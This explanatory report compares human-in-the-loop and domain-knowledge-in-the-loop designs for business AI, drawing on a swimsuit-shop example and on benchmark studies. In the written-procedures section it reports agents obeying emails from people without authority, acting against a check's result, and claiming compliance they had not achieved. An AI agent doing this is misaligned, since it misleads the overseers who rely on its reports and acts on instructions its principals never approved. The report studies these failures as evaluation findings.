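# Human-in-the-loop and domain-knowledge-in-the-loop designs for generative AI in business decisions

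## What are the two designs, and how do they differ?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or plans on request. Firms use it to help decide how much stock to order, what price to set or which strategy to follow. Most of these applications use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers, plans and instructions. An LLM's proposals can read well and still be wrong, and firms guard against this in two main ways. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person sees the AI's proposal and makes the final decision. In a domain-knowledge-in-the-loop design, the established theory, formulas or rules of a field shape, compute or check the AI's decision. A firm can use either design, both or neither.

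### One order, four ways

Suppose a swimsuit shop orders stock once a week. It has almost none left and has been selling about 50 suits a week. Unsold suits tie up money and space, but a customer who finds an empty rack buys elsewhere.

The owner might leave the order to an unaided LLM. It receives the stock figure, past sales, a product description and the date, and returns an order of 90 with the reason that school holidays start next week. The order goes straight to the supplier. If the LLM can also look up the stock figure and send the purchase order, it is an AI agent, an LLM connected to tools and data so it can carry out several steps by itself.

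Or the LLM proposes 90 and a manager decides. The manager has heard that roadworks will close the street from Tuesday, and orders 40.

Alternatively, the owner can tie the LLM to an ordering formula that calculates a target stock level from past sales, delivery time and the relative costs of having too much or too little stock. The formula gives 55. The LLM receives that number and the assumptions behind it, then raises it to 70 to allow for the holidays. Nobody at the shop checks the order before it goes out. This is an example of grounding, which means tying a model's output to an outside source such as a document, formula or rule.

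Finally, the shop can use all three. The manager sees the formula's 55 and the LLM's 70 with its reasons, remembers the roadworks, and orders 45.

The four versions differ in who has final authority over decisions and in what knowledge constrains the model.

| | No outside knowledge constrains the LLM | A formula, theory or rules constrain the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| **A machine has final authority** | Unaided LLM (orders 90) | Domain-knowledge-in-the-loop (orders 70) |
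| **A person has final authority** | Human-in-the-loop (LLM proposes 90, manager orders 40) | Both designs together (LLM proposes 70, manager orders 45) |

Real systems fit the table less neatly. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested several such arrangements, two of which belong in the top right cell for different reasons. In one, the LLM receives the formula's recommendation and may override it. In the other, the LLM only estimates uncertain quantities, such as demand, and the formula uses those estimates to set the final order. "Constrains" is therefore a matter of degree, because the formula limits the LLM much less when the LLM can override the result than when it can't.

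In another arrangement, a person sent the LLM written advice every four periods while the LLM continued to place the orders. This arrangement belongs in the top row because the person has influence but no final authority, though many people would call it human-in-the-loop. The experiment did not test the bottom left cell, because the formula was somewhere in the chain for every participant. The results therefore cannot establish how much a manager adds to an LLM without the formula.

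Firms also don't pick their row and column independently. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of what knowledge an AI system has to go on from the question of how much of the deciding it should get, for companies in general. But its framework links the answers by giving the AI more authority where the firm has captured the relevant knowledge and where mistakes are forgivable. That seems right, because a shop with a good formula has less need of a manager who checks every order than a shop without one.

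### What each design adds, and how each fails

A firm can tie a model only to knowledge that someone has written down. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) relies on an old distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can state and document, and tacit knowledge, the part of their experience and skill that they cannot fully put into words. It proposes turning the relevant tacit knowledge into written constraints before an AI system uses it. The roadworks are easy to write down once someone thinks to do so, but a buyer's sense that this year's colour will flop is much harder to put in writing, and for now it affects the order only if the buyer has a say in it.

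The designs also fail in different ways. A formula fails when its assumptions are wrong. If it assumes steady demand, it will order too little before a holiday, however exact the arithmetic. The typical failure of a person who reviews an AI's proposals is overreliance, which means accepting a proposal that their own judgment or other evidence should have led them to reject. A manager who has the roadworks notice on the desk and approves 90 anyway is overrelying on the model, even though the shop still formally has a human in the loop. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a trap for policymakers who respond to an algorithm's incapacities by adding a human to the process. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers once used to divide up work.

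The hope behind adding a person is complementarity, the case in which a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Baek and colleagues write this for a whole group of people as

$$CE = \bar{y}_{H+AI} - \max(\bar{y}_H,\; y_{AI}),$$

where the terms are the average performance of people working with the AI, the average performance of people alone, and the performance of the AI alone. A positive value is good news for the firm, but it proves less than one might think. Suppose one manager would earn 40 alone, another would earn 80, and the AI earns 60. The weaker manager copies the AI and gets 60; the stronger one ignores it and gets 80. Their average is now 70, against 60 for the managers alone and 60 for the AI, so the effect is +10. Yet neither manager has beaten the better of the AI and their own unaided work. For this reason Baek and colleagues define the effect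 for each individual as well, by comparing a person's result with the AI to the better of that same person's solo result and the AI's.

### Three measures of decision quality

Research on these designs measures "better" in three ways. The most direct is the result, such as the profit from an order or the clicks on a headline. Another is a rating by experts, which is often the only measure available when results come late or cannot be counted, as with a list of company objectives. Hunter, in *Human Expertise Improves AI Decision Quality*, reports on a study in *Decision Analysis* which found that generative AI could name viable objectives for an organisation, but that their overall quality fell short unless people intervened. The third measure is calibration, or how well confidence matches success. If a well-calibrated manager is 80% sure of each of a hundred decisions, about eighty should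 turn out well.

These measures can disagree even when the measurement is careful, because results depend partly on luck. The order for 90 swimsuits may pay off because of a freak heatwave, but an expert who knew only what the shop knew at the time would still be right to give it a low score. Luck averages out over hundreds of weekly orders, but a firm that chooses a strategy once every few years has too few results for that to happen.

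Businesses sometimes measure the wrong result. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common after an LLM was trained further on the outcomes of headline tests. People who judged the headlines clearly preferred those from a model whose training also included knowledge of why some headlines work. A publisher that counted only clicks would have had little reason to object to the clickbait.

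A well-calibrated manager can also make poor decisions. If a manager says each week that there is a 60% chance of selling out, and sells out in 60% of weeks, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the manager may be ordering far too little.

Baek and colleagues use "calibrated" in another sense, for how much more a method orders when running out becomes more costly relative to overstocking. In their data, the LLM alone earned more than the formula alone but was less calibrated in this sense. On a profit scale where 1 means meeting all demand with nothing left over, the LLM scored 0.494 and the formula 0.445. As costs shifted in favour of holding more stock, the share of periods with stock left over rose by nearly 13 percentage points under the formula, which is designed to handle this trade-off, and by less than 3 under the LLM.

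### Two meanings of "human-in-the-loop"

The loop was originally a control loop, in which a system compares where it is with where it should be and corrects the difference. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a report for NASA, recounts that early aircraft were unstable without their pilots, who were therefore part of that loop in the strict sense. Autopilots later took over the stabilising, and the pilot became a manager of the system. Smith notes that a person who is present gets command authority "by convention", but that command requires adequate information and the means to interrupt the automatic system. Smith adds that a pilot who may have to take over must actively monitor the loop throughout, so designers may as well give the pilot the work, including work that a machine could have done efficiently. Managers who approve an AI's orders are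 in much the same position as these pilots.

In machine learning, "human in the loop" has a different meaning. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as training an accurate prediction model at minimum cost by drawing on human knowledge and experience. People label examples or correct the model's output, and the finished model may then make decisions without human oversight. *Human In The Loop*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, covers both this meaning and decision support, in which software makes recommendations and a human makes the final decision. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), combines the two meanings in one definition, under which people may guide the system, correct its errors or make the final decision.

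*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the confusion to the merging of three traditions. In aviation, the person must prevent harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's interactions become training data. One employee can fill more than one of these roles. idw's *Human in the Loop 4.0* (2026), a research news release, describes work by Hoberg, Imdahl and Schmidt on more than 475,000 order-related decisions at a commercial vehicle manufacturer. They propose that planners keep the decisions where their corrections are likely to help, and that those corrections also be used to improve the algorithm.

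Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, propose splitting the term to end the ambiguity. They would keep "human-in-the-loop" for systems like a video recommender, where people give feedback but the AI chooses what to show. They would use "AI-in-the-loop" for systems where a person makes the decision with the AI's help, such as software that warns a physician prescribing a steroid that the patient has diabetes, leaving the physician to decide whether to change the prescription. Their test is whether the system would exist without the AI. Doctors prescribed drugs and shops ordered stock before such software existed, and their table of examples accordingly lists inventory management among the tasks where a human decides and the AI supplies estimates.

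The split affects how a system should be evaluated. Accuracy may be a fair measure for the recommender, but it is a poor one for the physician's software, which should be judged by its effect on the physician's decisions and on the patient. Likewise, an accurate forecast of swimsuit sales doesn't help the shop if the manager misreads it.

The idea dates back to at least 2022, when Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* urged designers to put the AI in the loop and leave humans in charge. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that renaming doesn't help, because only learning systems, in which feedback keeps improving the machine, contain a real loop. Most deployed decision systems apply what a model learned earlier, so swapping the human and the computer leaves the metaphor misleading. This is a fair objection to the metaphor, but it doesn't address the practical question of who decides.

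Baek and colleagues still use the older name, calling inventory management human-in-the-loop because software makes recommendations and human experts make the final decision. From here on, this report uses the term only in that sense, which excludes a supervisor who is "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes the two roles by whether the process needs the person in order to produce a decision. A manager who must approve every order before it goes out is in the loop, while one who can step in to stop orders that go out by default is on the loop. Neither position guarantees that the person thinks about the decision, and the same paper notes that rubber-stamping every decision does not make someone an overseer.

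### The other design has no settled name

"Domain-knowledge-in-the-loop" has no comparable history. Nobody seems to have coined it in a founding paper, and it is best taken as a plain description. Researchers who build such systems use other terms. Sudhir speaks of "knowledge/theory-guided" training and of theory-based guidance for chatbots. Baek and colleagues call an LLM that works with an ordering formula "OR-augmented", after operations research (OR), the mathematical study of decisions such as ordering, scheduling and routing. Marx and colleagues write of "knowledge grounding", and Auton Lab's *Informed Machine Learning* uses its title phrase for work that builds expert knowledge into AI systems. These terms cover different techniques. Some change the model during training and others give it knowledge when a decision is made, but in all of them knowledge from outside the model's ordinary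 training data influences the output.

The closest wording is probably "Human-in-the-Loop Domain Knowledge Prompting", a method in *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026) for tuning software. An LLM proposes up to ten claims about how a system's features affect its performance. A specialist marks each claim as valid, in need of modification, invalid or unsure, and only the valid and corrected claims enter a rule set, which then stays fixed. Although the name suggests both designs, this is a domain-knowledge design by the test of final authority, because the specialist approves the knowledge but never sees the individual choices the software makes with it.

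The two designs are distinct even though domain knowledge also comes from people. In the example, people write the formulas and rules beforehand, for all cases, while the manager judges this week's order using this week's news. *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge* (2021) makes the same distinction, treating a biologist as the human in the loop and the knowledge obtained from that biologist as a separate input to the machine.

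Both designs have precursors much older than LLMs. For the human-in-the-loop design, these include decision-support software, which gave managers calculations and left the choice to them. IBM made this division of labour a principle in a 1979 training manual, reasoning that nobody can hold a computer accountable and that it therefore "must never make a management decision" (Bonderud, 2025, *AI decision-making*). The domain-knowledge design goes back at least to the "advice taker", a program that the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed in 1959. Natarajan and colleagues treat it as the start of the effort to build AI systems that work with people's advice. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s then stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and applied them case by case. *The future of human-AI collaboration* (2021) contrasts learning systems that involve people with these older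 knowledge-based systems, whose stores of knowledge were rather static. Unlike the older systems, an LLM can depart from a rule that no longer fits, but somebody still has to notice when the rule itself is out of date.

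## How is domain knowledge built into an AI's decisions?

Besides fine-tuning (further training a finished model on examples from one task), firms have four main ways to build knowledge into an LLM's decisions. They can fetch documents when a question comes in, load a written procedure into the prompt (the text the model works from), have the model call a calculator or solver, or check its output against rules and block whatever fails. These methods are listed roughly from least to most binding on the model. For example, payment software can block an improper refund even if the LLM overlooked the refund policy in its prompt.

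Suppose the swimsuit shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, and an AI agent answers its email. A customer writes on day 45 that the seam of a €120 suit has split and asks for a refund. Under the shop's policy, faulty items qualify for a partial refund for up to 180 days, once the customer has sent a photo. The amount shrinks evenly to zero over that time.

### Retrieved documents

In retrieval, search software compares the customer's message with the shop's stored documents and copies the closest passages into the prompt. The LLM writes its answer from the message and those passages. If the clause on faulty items is among them, the agent can ask for a photo. But because the message mentions a refund and 45 days, the closest match may be the ordinary 30-day rule, and the agent then wrongly refuses the refund. The search may also return last year's policy. Even with the right clause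 in the prompt, the LLM can misapply it.

Agents seem to fail more often because they misapply the right document than because they can't find it. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank help desk with about 700 interlinked documents, where an agent has to find the relevant policy and then make the right changes to a customer's account. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses the same help desk, cites published success rates of around 25% for leading models. When testers put the necessary documents directly in the prompt, the best models still reach only about 40%. On those figures, perfect search would let agents complete about 15 more tasks in a hundred, and 60 would still fail.

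Documents can also be too general to decide a particular case. In the software-tuning tests of *What Should an LLM Know?*, an LLM ranked among the best methods on 33 of 49 tasks when it received passages from manuals, and on 36 without them. The manuals helped least where a system had many interacting settings, probably because manuals seldom describe such combinations. Returns policies similarly rarely cover combinations of circumstances, such as a faulty sale item that was bought with a voucher and received as a gift.

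### Written procedures

A procedure tells the agent what to do, in order. Developers now often package procedures as "skills", which are folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts or templates. The agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and loads the full text if it judges the skill relevant. The shop's skill for late returns might tell the agent to look up the delivery date, ask whether the item is faulty, request a photo, calculate the amount and get the customer's agreement before paying. The procedure fails when the agent never opens the skill, skips a step, or gives in to a customer who refuses to send a photo.

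*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help by running the same 87 tasks with and without them, on 18 combinations of model and agent software. Skills written by people with experience in the field raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The rate rose from 19.1% to 33.3% on finance and economics tasks, and from 40.5% to 53.0% on office work. The average gain probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the team discarded candidate tasks on which the conditions showed no measurable difference.

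Compact and standard-length skills added around 20 percentage points, while comprehensive documentation added only 0.7, so pasting a whole operations manual into the prompt is unlikely to help much. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the agents did worse with the skill than without it, often because it prescribed one complicated procedure without indicating when a simpler one would do.

Having the LLM write its own skills would spare experts the work, but when Li and colleagues had agents do this before each task, success fell 8 to 12 points below the rate with no skill, partly because some instructions were confidently wrong and partly because agents never found some of the skills they had written. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) got much better results by adding feedback. Its agent drafts a skill, studies where an agent using it fails, and revises it. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, these skills reached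 60.7%, against 56.4% for expert-written ones.

On the finance tasks, by contrast, expert-written skills did best, reaching 37.8%, compared with 26.7% for the tuned skills and 28.9% for the agent without any skill. Nine tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion. A more general reason for caution is that tuning needs an automatic test to score each attempt, and a shop has no such test for whether it was right to refund a particular late return.

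Both studies gave the agent a small set of relevant skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) added distracting skills from a collection of 34,000, and performance dropped substantially as the agent had to choose which to use. This matters for most large firms, which have hundreds of overlapping procedures.

An agent that has found the right procedure may still not follow it. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated companies with email, chat, spreadsheets and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and gave them routine jobs in areas such as finance, HR and insurance. The best of 30 model configurations met every requirement in 36.2% of attempts. Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the top configurations' scores, so agents often did most of the job. But the failures were worrying because agents obeyed an email from someone with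 no authority to make the request, or carried out a required check and then acted against its result. Some reported that they had complied when they hadn't.

Pressure from customers makes this worse. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested voice agents on simulated phone calls, including requests to replace a payment card, a procedure that involves freezing the card. When the caller demanded a replacement without the freeze, the agents handled 1 call in 33 correctly. The conversations stayed fluent, so a supervisor listening in might not have noticed anything wrong.

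A correct outcome can also hide such lapses. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The agents reached the right business result in 69.3% of 840 runs, but in only 13.8% did they also follow the required process, which might include telling customers about their rights. The second measure is strict because failing any requirement, however minor, fails the whole run. An LLM also did part of the grading, and software engineers rather than lawyers reviewed the rules. Still, a firm that audited only the business result would miss most of what went wrong in these runs.

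Agents seem to fail mostly by leaving required work undone. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on business software that holds customer records. In tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents obeyed all of them in 91.2% of attempts but fully completed the task in only 66.8%. Of the 876 failures, 644 involved no forbidden action. In the refund case, such an agent would avoid overpaying but fail to ask for the photo.

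### Calls to a calculator or solver

LLMs are an awkward tool for exact calculation, so a firm can hand that part to ordinary software. The LLM reads the customer's message and the order record, picks out the values, and passes them to a function. The function returns a number, and the LLM puts it in the reply. For the split seam, the shop's function computes

$$\text{refund} = 120 \times \left(1 - \frac{45}{180}\right) = 90.$$

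A solver works the same way on larger problems, such as finding the cheapest set of delivery routes that meets every deadline.

The function now does the arithmetic correctly, but the LLM can still give it the wrong inputs. If the customer placed the order 60 days ago and the LLM passes that figure instead of the 45 days since delivery, the function returns €80, and nothing about the number looks odd. In the airline customer service tests in *LedgerAgent* (2026), wrong values in otherwise correct software calls accounted for 33.9% of failures, and actions the agent should have taken but didn't accounted for 47.7%. Most of these calls changed bookings rather than solved equations, so the figures are only a rough guide to failures with solvers. The agent may also be unable to get a complicated solver working. This happened in the tests by Li and colleagues, where the instructions in a skill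 that did harm sent the agent to such a solver.

Like the ordering formula, the refund formula constrains the LLM only loosely if the LLM may override it, for instance by offering an angry customer €120. The constraint is firm if the payment system takes the amount directly from the function.

### Checks that block an output

A rule check runs after the LLM proposes an action. It tests the action and the relevant records against a list of conditions, then either allows the action or blocks it, usually with a reason that the agent can act on. The shop's check might refuse any late refund unless there is a photo on file and the amount matches the formula. An agent that skipped the photo would get an error and have to request the photo.

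The check catches only the mistakes its rules cover. If nobody wrote a rule against refunding the same suit twice, the second refund goes through. Out-of-date rules can also block refunds the shop owes. If the supplier recalled this batch last week and the shop promised everyone a full refund, the check will block each of those €120 refunds until somebody changes it.

In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) compared several kinds of check using simulated airline customers. The agent had to refuse a change forbidden by the airline's policy in 24 of the tasks and carry out a permitted change in 26. They ran each task four times.

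| Check on the agent | Forbidden changes handled correctly | Permitted changes completed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| Fixed program code | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| A second LLM that reviews each change | 100% | 44.2% | 71.0% |
| A guide that tracks the whole procedure | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% |

The code checks stopped nearly all the forbidden changes, but the agent then completed only half as many of the permitted ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong refund hurts the business compared with an angry customer. It also depends on the measure of success, because the agent with code checks does slightly better than the agent without them, at 52% against 46%, if a task counts only when all four runs succeed.

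A second LLM can take the conversation into account, which code does badly, but the check then has an LLM's weaknesses. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a case in which the checking model accepted the agent's statement that a gift card would cover a fare difference of $192. The booking system then rejected the payment because the balance was too low. In another case, the checking model blocked a valid request by requiring specific wording, although the customer had clearly agreed. For the first kind of error, the paper suggests making the checker rely on records instead of the agent's account of them. The shop's checker would therefore look for the photo in the file, whatever the agent reports.

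A check on proposed actions cannot catch an agent's omissions. In the telecom tasks that Kang and colleagues ran, much of the procedure consists of diagnosing a fault and talking the customer through a fix, with no account change for a check to inspect. Reviewing each change raised the success rate there only from 38.4% to 40.6%, while their guide raised it to 86.6%. The guide turns the policy into a map of steps, tracks where each request stands, and reminds the agent of the next unmet step before it replies. It is less strict than a hard block, since an agent that ignores the reminder and immediately repeats the forbidden call can get through, but it did better because it also supplied the missing steps.

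Checking an LLM's proposals against rules seems to add a benefit that instructions alone do not. In *What Should an LLM Know?*, an LLM that wrote rules for a tuning problem and then proposed settings did no better than one that wrote no rules. Both were among the best methods on 36 of 49 tasks. When the LLM also checked each proposal against its rules, it was among the best on 44. Without the check, it had written sensible rules but then broken them when proposing settings.

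*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* separates hard constraints, which every output must satisfy, from soft ones, which allow exceptions and judgment. The photo requirement is hard, so the shop can put it in code. "Be generous to regular customers" is soft. A code check would need fixed definitions of "regular" and "generous" that would probably soon need changing, so this rule belongs in the prompt.

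### Writing down what experts know

The usual way to record tacit knowledge is to interview experts about specific cases, because they often find it easier to say what they would do with a particular suit and customer than to state a general rule.

In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) describe how they built specialists' knowledge into an agent at Siemens that draws charts from engineering simulations. They interviewed two specialists, one in the simulation software and one in data visualisation, for 60 to 90 minutes each, asking how they normally work and giving them example tasks. Some of the answers were if-then rules, such as checking whether a simulation has settled on a stable result before analysing anything else, which the team turned into program code. The rest were design guidelines, such as keeping a chart to two variables and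 using dashed lines for values that have not yet settled, which the team put into the LLM's instructions. Early trials showed that neither code nor instructions were enough alone.

The team compared this agent with a baseline that had the same kind of retrieval from manuals and code examples but none of the experts' rules. Twelve evaluators rated the output in five scenarios on a scale from 0 to 3. The agent averaged 2.60 and the baseline 0.85, a reported gain of 206%. The low baseline inflates the percentage, but a difference of 1.75 points on this scale is still large.

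The test was small, though. The team selected the five scenarios from a larger number, and they cover only three types of chart, the same three for which it had collected extra rules after seeing poor early results. Much of the gap comes from two scenarios in which the baseline crammed 14 variables into one chart and made it unreadable. The agent also differed from the baseline in several ways, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the coded rules contributed and how much the written guidelines did. The study does establish something fairly modest but useful, which is that a few hours with two specialists produced rules that fixed specific, visible faults that a pile of manuals had not fixed.

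Interviews miss some of what experts know, and other projects have used other methods. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, which describes a system that marks practice exams, drew on visits to schools and tutoring centres to see how teachers mark exam answers. Official marking guides covered part of the teachers' judgment, but other parts were hard to capture, such as how the density of technical terms in a paragraph hints at whether a student understands the topic. In a project with an audit office, disagreements between the AI's output and the auditors exposed inconsistencies in the office's written criteria, which the office then refined. A shop could do the same by having its clerks review a month of the agent's refund decisions and explain each one they would have made differently.

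### Having experts vet the model's claims

The expert review in *What Should an LLM Know?* is based on the idea that correcting a draft is usually easier than writing one. Nine specialists reviewed 61 claims that the LLM had drafted. They marked 47 as valid, 8 as in need of modification and 1 as invalid, and were unsure about 5. The invalid claim was that one database safeguard should stay on because another was off, and the specialist replied that this made no sense as a precaution. A typical modification narrowed a claim that was too broad. For example, one claim was that changing requirements make a software project more expensive and leave teams idle, and the specialist pointed out that this doesn't hold for tiny changes. After the first round, the specialists answered follow-up questions about settings that the LLM had proposed using their rules.

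Vetting the rules improved results somewhat. The LLM was among the best methods on 7 of 8 tasks with the vetted rules, 6 with no rules, and 5 with rules it wrote and checked itself. Its typical result with the vetted rules was better than with no rules on 7 tasks and equal on the eighth. But a simple search method that uses no LLM and takes a fraction of a second was also among the best on 7 tasks, though its typical results were slightly worse.

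The study also did not test the same claims without vetting, so its results can't show how much the vetting helped. The unvetted list might have done nearly as well, since the specialists accepted three quarters of the claims unchanged, or the one bad claim might have ruined the database task.

For one of the tasks, two specialists reviewed the same claims and arrived at different sets of rules, one with eight rules and the other with six. Both sets led to the same typical result, which is reassuring for a firm worried about picking the right expert, although this is a single case.

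### What carries over from engineering

Both of these studies come from engineering, and I would not expect the size of their gains to carry over to business decisions. In the tuning study, a computer could look up how well each proposed setting performed, so a bad rule would show up quickly. The shop learns much later, if ever, whether a generous refund kept a customer. Customers also argue, and the phone-call tests show how that affects a procedure. A returns policy may change within the year, while the rule that a simulation must settle before anyone analyses it will still hold.

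The working methods transfer better to the shop. It can sort its clerks' answers into rules for code and guidelines for the prompt, as the Siemens team did. It can have the LLM draft twenty claims about late returns and ask an experienced clerk to mark them, which also records who approved what. It should also compare the LLM with a cheap method that doesn't use one, as the tuning study did. For refunds, this might be a web form with three questions, which may handle most cases.

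### Don't stronger models already know all this?

Skills that teach public theory may soon add little, because each new generation of models has absorbed more of the textbooks. An LLM hardly needs a skill that explains what a discount is, for example. Li and colleagues found that skills produced the smallest gains in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7 points, and in software engineering, at 11.6, which models' training covers well. The gain in natural science was 28.8 points.

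An LLM can state a theory and still fail to apply it, however. The LLM in the tuning tests broke rules that it had just written. In the experiments by Baek and colleagues, the LLM alone barely adjusted its orders when the cost of running out changed, although the theory of that trade-off is standard in operations textbooks. The stronger models in the skills tests also still benefited from expert-written skills. The model with the best unaided score, 51.5%, gained 15.8 points from them, while the weakest gained only 4.1.

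A firm's own rules and data, however, were never in the textbooks. Panavas and colleagues built their test around this point. They changed the approval limits, deadlines and named authorities in every task's handbook, so that an agent relying on its memory of a typical company policy would get the answer wrong. A better model may read such a handbook more carefully, which would help a lot given the scores above, but it would still need the handbook. For example, somebody at the shop chose the 180-day limit on refunds for split seams, and a model could not infer that limit from general knowledge.

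## Does a person who decides last improve the decision?

A person who decides with an AI's advice usually does better than the same person without it. On average, though, the pair does worse than whichever of the two is better at the task alone. Some pairs do better than either would alone, but a firm can't expect this merely from giving a manager the final decision, because people follow bad advice, override good advice and often can't tell the two apart.

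### The average across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used AI that was not generative. Each one measured how people performed alone, how the AI performed alone and how the two performed together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision, so the results bear directly on the human-in-the-loop design.

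The experiments scored performance in different units, so the team converted each result to a common scale:

$$g \approx \frac{CE}{s}$$

Here *CE* is the complementarity effect for a group, as defined earlier, and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. The full version of the formula also corrects for small samples. The average was −0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score 2.3 points below the better of people alone and AI alone. It would score 6.4 points above people alone, because the average effect for that comparison was 0.64. Comparing person by person, as in the earlier example of the two managers, would either leave the shortfall the same or make it larger.

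The result depended largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, and when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from the same research project show this difference. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. With photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see when the AI has misidentified one, but readers have little evidence for telling whether a well-written review is fake.

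This benchmark is demanding because it assumes the firm knows in advance which of the two is better. A hotel site that didn't know, and chose between its staff and the AI at random, would expect to be right 64% of the time. Staff with the AI's advice did better than that. Many firms don't know which is better when they first buy an AI system, so a human reviewer is a reasonable hedge at that stage, but it is harder to justify once the firm has measured how well each performs.

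In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. As of October 26, 2026, it covers 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, so the earlier pattern still holds with LLMs.

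The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and leaving out eight outliers among them shrinks the figure to 0.20. The team checked only 30 papers at each step of the agents' work, although a second AI model rechecked the numbers from another 30 and found no errors. Results also vary widely between experiments, and very little of that variation is due to chance, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular firm.

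Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues had found only three experiments with such a fixed split, too few to conclude anything. The newer finding is still a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. But it suggests that asking a manager to approve a finished proposal is one of the weaker ways to involve one.

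The kind of task also matters. In the 2024 analysis, the combination lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose among set options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is too large to be due to chance. In the newer data, AI alone beats people alone by a wide margin on decisions, while the two perform about equally on creative work.

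*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which 791 professionals worked on real product development problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it, which suggests that AI can be useful for creative work. This comparison doesn't show how well the AI would have done by itself. For a shop, the lesson would be to use an LLM freely to draft five possible autumn promotions, but to be more careful about how its recommendations influence the choice among them.

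### Reasons that persuade

A field experiment casts some doubt on the idea that people can spot an AI's bad arguments if it gives its reasons, which managers often want it to do. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. They asked 72 experts and 156 students and recent graduates to screen 48 entries to a health equity competition. A timer gave the screeners two and a half minutes to pass or reject each entry. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI advice, a bare recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with a written rationale.

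Screeners rejected 32% of entries without AI advice, 38% with bare recommendations, and 43% with recommendations that included reasons. Across both kinds of advice, AI made rejection 9 percentage points more likely. Including reasons made no difference to how often screeners followed GPT-4's factual objections, but they followed its objections on matters of opinion 12 points more often when reasons were included. The experts and students responded in much the same way.

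That is roughly the opposite of what a firm would want, since an LLM's reasons deserve the least weight on matters of opinion. GPT-4 produced its rationale by the same word-by-word prediction as its verdict, so the rationale is a plausible case for the verdict, and a screener can't treat it as a record of how the model reached the verdict.

The extra rejections partly reflect where the researchers set GPT-4's pass mark, although *The Future of Decision-Making*, the HBS AI Institute's summary for executives, presents them as a sign of rigour. The organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, and the researchers set the pass mark with that in mind, so GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48. When GPT-4 passed an entry, its advice made screeners about 10 percentage points more likely to pass it too. With a lower pass mark, GPT-4's advice might well have made the screeners more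 lenient overall.

In a later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that screeners who received AI advice, with or without reasons, outperformed those who received none. Adding reasons made screeners more likely to follow the advice but did not further improve their screening. There were also signs that the reasons led screeners to reject unconventional entries with high potential.

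*AutoAnalysis* reports that people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave explanations. This can be reconciled with the finding above if explanations mainly make people follow the AI more. Following it more will raise scores wherever the AI is better than the person, whether or not the person has become any better at judging its advice.

One response is to withhold the AI's reasons for its recommendations. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a framework for using LLMs in product development, recommends this when people screen ideas, and also recommends having the AI make the strongest case for each idea before anyone scores it. Withholding reasons seems sensible for a first screening of several hundred ideas, but less so for a single large investment, where the board will want to know what the recommendation depends on.

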